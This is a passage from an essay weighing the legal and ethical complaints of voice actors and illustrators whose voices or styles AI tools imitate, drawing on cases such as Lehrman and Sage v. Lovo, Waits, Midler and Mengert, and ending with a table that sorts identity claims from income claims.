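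Oetken made a similar point against Lehrman and Sage, who in their own complaint attributed their lost sales mainly to the clones' lower cost. The parties also dispute how much the actors lost to Lovo's clones. Lovo said sales of the two voices were negligible, whereas the actors allege that Lehrman's was the default voice in its software.

An actor can lose more than a few jobs if a similar voice turns up everywhere. One witness for Lehrman and Sage said that unauthorised use "waters down the actor's product". In the 1960s the comedian Bert Lahr sued over a commercial in which a cartoon duck had a voice like his, and an appeals court accepted that the imitation might saturate his audience and shrink his market. Noonan rejected this argument for Midler because she didn't make commercials. The argument fits the actor in case C much better, since the actor and the synthetic narrator compete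 for the same jobs.

Listeners may also wrongly believe the actor is involved. The label is supposed to prevent this, but it usually appears on the page where a client buys the narration, not in the finished audio. Friends and colleagues who heard the podcast told Lehrman or Sage that the voice was almost identical to his.

A label stating that software produced the voice may mislead even if it stays attached, because some listeners will assume that the actor sold the company permission to clone the voice. Waits's complaint was largely that anyone who recognised the voice would similarly conclude that he had agreed to advertise corn chips, which made him look like a hypocrite. To prevent this, the company in case C would have to state on the label that the narrator resembles a real actor who was not involved, which it is unlikely to do.

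Finally, the actor can lose control over how their voice is used. An actor who would refuse to narrate a political advertisement or a casino's website cannot stop the synthetic voice from being used for either. If the company cloned the actor's recordings, Kirkpatrick's right against conscription covers this, since the company uses a real voice as raw material for performances the actor never gave. The label does not remove that complaint. If the voices match by accident, however, the company has not taken anything from the actor.

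### People who naturally sound alike

Oetken considered a new voice actor who happens to sound very much like Lehrman or Sage. Trademark law does not require intent, so under the actors' theory they could sue the newcomer just for working. He thought this would burden competition and free expression far too heavily. His example also rules out the moral view that sounding like someone is enough to wrong them. The newcomer may take half of Sage's clients, but like the new bakery, they would harm a competitor without wronging anyone.

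The newcomer's defence is strong because people have only one natural voice and need it to earn a living. But a company that offers a menu of synthetic voices can raise a voice's pitch a little, slow its delivery or withdraw it without anyone losing the ability to speak. So even if the match in case C began as an accident, the company has little excuse for refusing to change the voice once the actor points it out.

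Google says a real person is behind the synthetic voice, which makes this harder. If an actor who naturally sounds like Greene recorded the original, that actor was entitled to sell the use of their voice, and changing the presenter might cost them money. But if Google picked the actor because of the resemblance, or adjusted the result to sound more like Greene, it did roughly what Ford's agency did with Hedwig. Listeners cannot tell from the podcast which of these happened, because that depends on Google's reasons and would have to be established from its records.

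### Why a style is not a likeness

The unnamed pictures in case D imitate the style of a living illustrator, Hollie Mengert. A style is a way of working, such as a preference for certain lines, colours and compositions. Mengert could change hers at any time, and with enough practice other people could learn to draw much as she does, but they could not learn to have her face.

Singing falls between voice and style because it depends on both the singer's body and the way they sing. Frito-Lay's lawyers argued that the advertisement had copied Waits's style but not his voice, and Waits's own lawyer conceded that style was unprotected. Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar case in 1970, after a tyre company licensed her hit "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" and hired singers who allegedly imitated her voice, style and appearance. The court held that awarding her damages for the use of the song would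 clash with copyright law.

The argument for free imitation is that artists learn by copying their teachers and rivals, and that no one could work if every style of drawing had an owner. If illustrators have no right to exclusive use of a style, others do not wrong them by adopting it. Imitation can still harm them, though, because an imitator can take their clients just as an ordinary competitor can.

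Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey extended this argument to machines in *Fair Learning* (2021). They hold that developers should generally be free to train on copyrighted works, because training mostly extracts ideas and patterns that copyright doesn't protect. They find it harder to defend a system trained to produce songs like those of a single singer, such as Ariana Grande. Kozinski expressed the same concern for people who build on others' work in his dissent in *White v. Samsung*.

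The law also leaves people less free to imitate a style than is commonly assumed. Sobel's *Elements of Style* (2024) disputes the view that copyright never protects style, because courts comparing two works often consider features that most people would call stylistic. In 1987, for instance, a federal court in New York found that a film poster infringed Saul Steinberg's well-known magazine cover of the view from Manhattan. The judge remarked that style is one ingredient of expression. But the poster also borrowed details of Steinberg's picture, so the case does not show that anyone can own a style alone.

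### The artist's name

Many users ask for a style by typing an artist's name. The name refers to one person, even though many artists could share the style, and Mengert minded this most. Using an artist's name this way can also damage their reputation and business. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that users of one image generator had used the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, in about 93,000 requests. Rutkowski had searched for his name online and found pictures he had not made. Clients who look for an illustrator and find hundreds of imitations may give up or hire the wrong person.

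In August 2024 a federal judge in California let a group of artists proceed with a claim that Midjourney, an image generator, had falsely implied their endorsement. The company's chief executive had published a list of thousands of artists whose styles the model could supposedly imitate. The claim was based on the use of the artists' names, so it would have been much weaker if the company had described the styles without naming anyone.

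In Case D, the published pictures don't carry the name, but the user may have typed it in the prompt. If a user types "in the style of Hollie Mengert" and publishes the result without comment, no viewer learns the name, so nobody mistakes the picture's origin. The user has still relied on Mengert's reputation to get the picture. That seems no worse than an art director telling a junior illustrator to draw something like Mengert's work, which happens often and few people would call wrong.

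### Lost commissions

Image generators have probably taken work from illustrators. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) found that after these tools became available, posts for image-creation jobs on a large online freelancing platform fell by 17 per cent relative to posts for jobs that depend on manual skills. This comparison separates the effect of the new tools from a general decline in freelance hiring, but the study measures job posts, not illustrators' earnings.

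The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members in January 2024 and received nearly 800 replies. About a quarter of the illustrators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37 per cent said it had reduced their earnings. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

Neither result shows that imitation of individual styles caused the losses. A client who wants a cheap picture of a fox for a newsletter usually doesn't care whose style it is in. As with narration, the illustrator would lose most of that work even to a generator that couldn't imitate any particular artist. A model that imitates one artist's style does additional harm in the smaller market of clients who already want that artist, such as a publisher that needs a fourth cover to match the three an illustrator has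 drawn. One such client may provide a large part of a freelancer's income.

### Thirty-two illustrations

The strongest complaint about style models concerns their training data. In *AI Art Is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze concludes that image generators involve an unethical theft of labour. Goetze adds that, if this is right, many other applications of AI depend on theft too.

Artists still have their pictures after a model is trained on them, just as the person in case A still has the holiday photo, but the two cases differ in how much each contributor matters. A model trained on billions of photos would be the same without any one of them, whereas the model that Ogbogu Kalu built of Mengert's style would not exist without her 32 illustrations. Kalu turned years of her work into something that can do the same job. A human admirer who studies Mengert's pictures also benefits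 from her labour without paying for it, but needs years of practice and can then produce only as much as one person can.

The scale of AI imitation changes what artists can reasonably be taken to accept when they publish. Illustrators have always known that others would study their work and that a few would become rivals, but they had no reason to expect that publishing a portfolio would let someone produce a substitute for them within hours. Scale alone does not make learning theft, since a very fast human imitator would not be a thief. But Mengert has a fair claim to be asked or paid, even if nobody may own the style.

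Goetze's complaint is about the person who did the work, but copyright often protects someone else. Clients such as Disney own some of Mengert's pictures, so the clients would be entitled to sue over copying them, and Mengert would not. A licence fee for training might also go to those companies.

### Style as part of the self

Some artists regard their style as part of who they are. Mengert called the imitation "invasive", a word usually used for intrusions on the body or home. The guitarist Carlos Santana sued over a beer commercial in which an imitator played "Black Magic Woman" in his style, and settled out of court. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the singer Chris Isaak then demanded that a car company withdraw an advertisement with a guitar part like the one in "Wicked Game".

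A guitar tone can identify a musician, and many listeners would recognize Santana's playing before his speaking voice. If recognition were all that mattered, as in *White v. Samsung*, it would be hard to justify protecting a voice but not a famous way of playing. But a right in a style would also restrict people who had acquired that style honestly. If Mengert taught a student who came to draw as she does, forbidding the student to work that way would take away something the student had learned and made their own, much as the trademark claim would have silenced the newcomer with Sage's voice.

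So artists are right to feel that a style is personal, but that feeling does not give them control over other people's use of it. It is better evidence that imitation can distress artists, which is a harm once they know of it. Artists have a separate complaint if viewers mistakenly think they made a picture, especially one they would find repugnant. That complaint concerns the artist's name and reputation, and it would apply equally to a forgery in a style the artist had never used.

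### Identity or income

We can judge how much a complaint rests on identity by asking whether it would remain if the output resembled nobody, and how much it rests on income by asking whether payment would settle it even if nobody had asked permission.

| Complaint | Would it remain if the output resembled nobody? | Would payment without permission settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clients switch to cheap synthetic narration or pictures | Yes | Mostly |
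| Clients choose the imitation because they want one person's sound or manner | No | Mostly |
| Listeners think that an actor agreed to a job | No | No |
| A cloned voice says things that the actor would refuse to say | No | No |
| A developer trains a model on one artist's work | Yes | Partly |
| Users attach an artist's name to generated pictures | Yes | No |

The actor in case C can make complaints of both kinds. If the company cloned the actor's voice from recordings, the claim about control remains even if the actor loses no work. If the match is an accident, the actor can complain only of lost income and the risk that listeners will draw the wrong conclusion. The illustrator in case D, whose name appears nowhere, has a claim mainly about labour, which is strong only if the developer trained the model on the illustrator's own pictures.

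The jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his singing, $75,000 for damage to his standing and future fees, and $200,000 for the injury to his feelings. More than half of the $375,000 was therefore for harm that he would not have accepted for a fee, since he had been turning down offers to do commercials for ten years.
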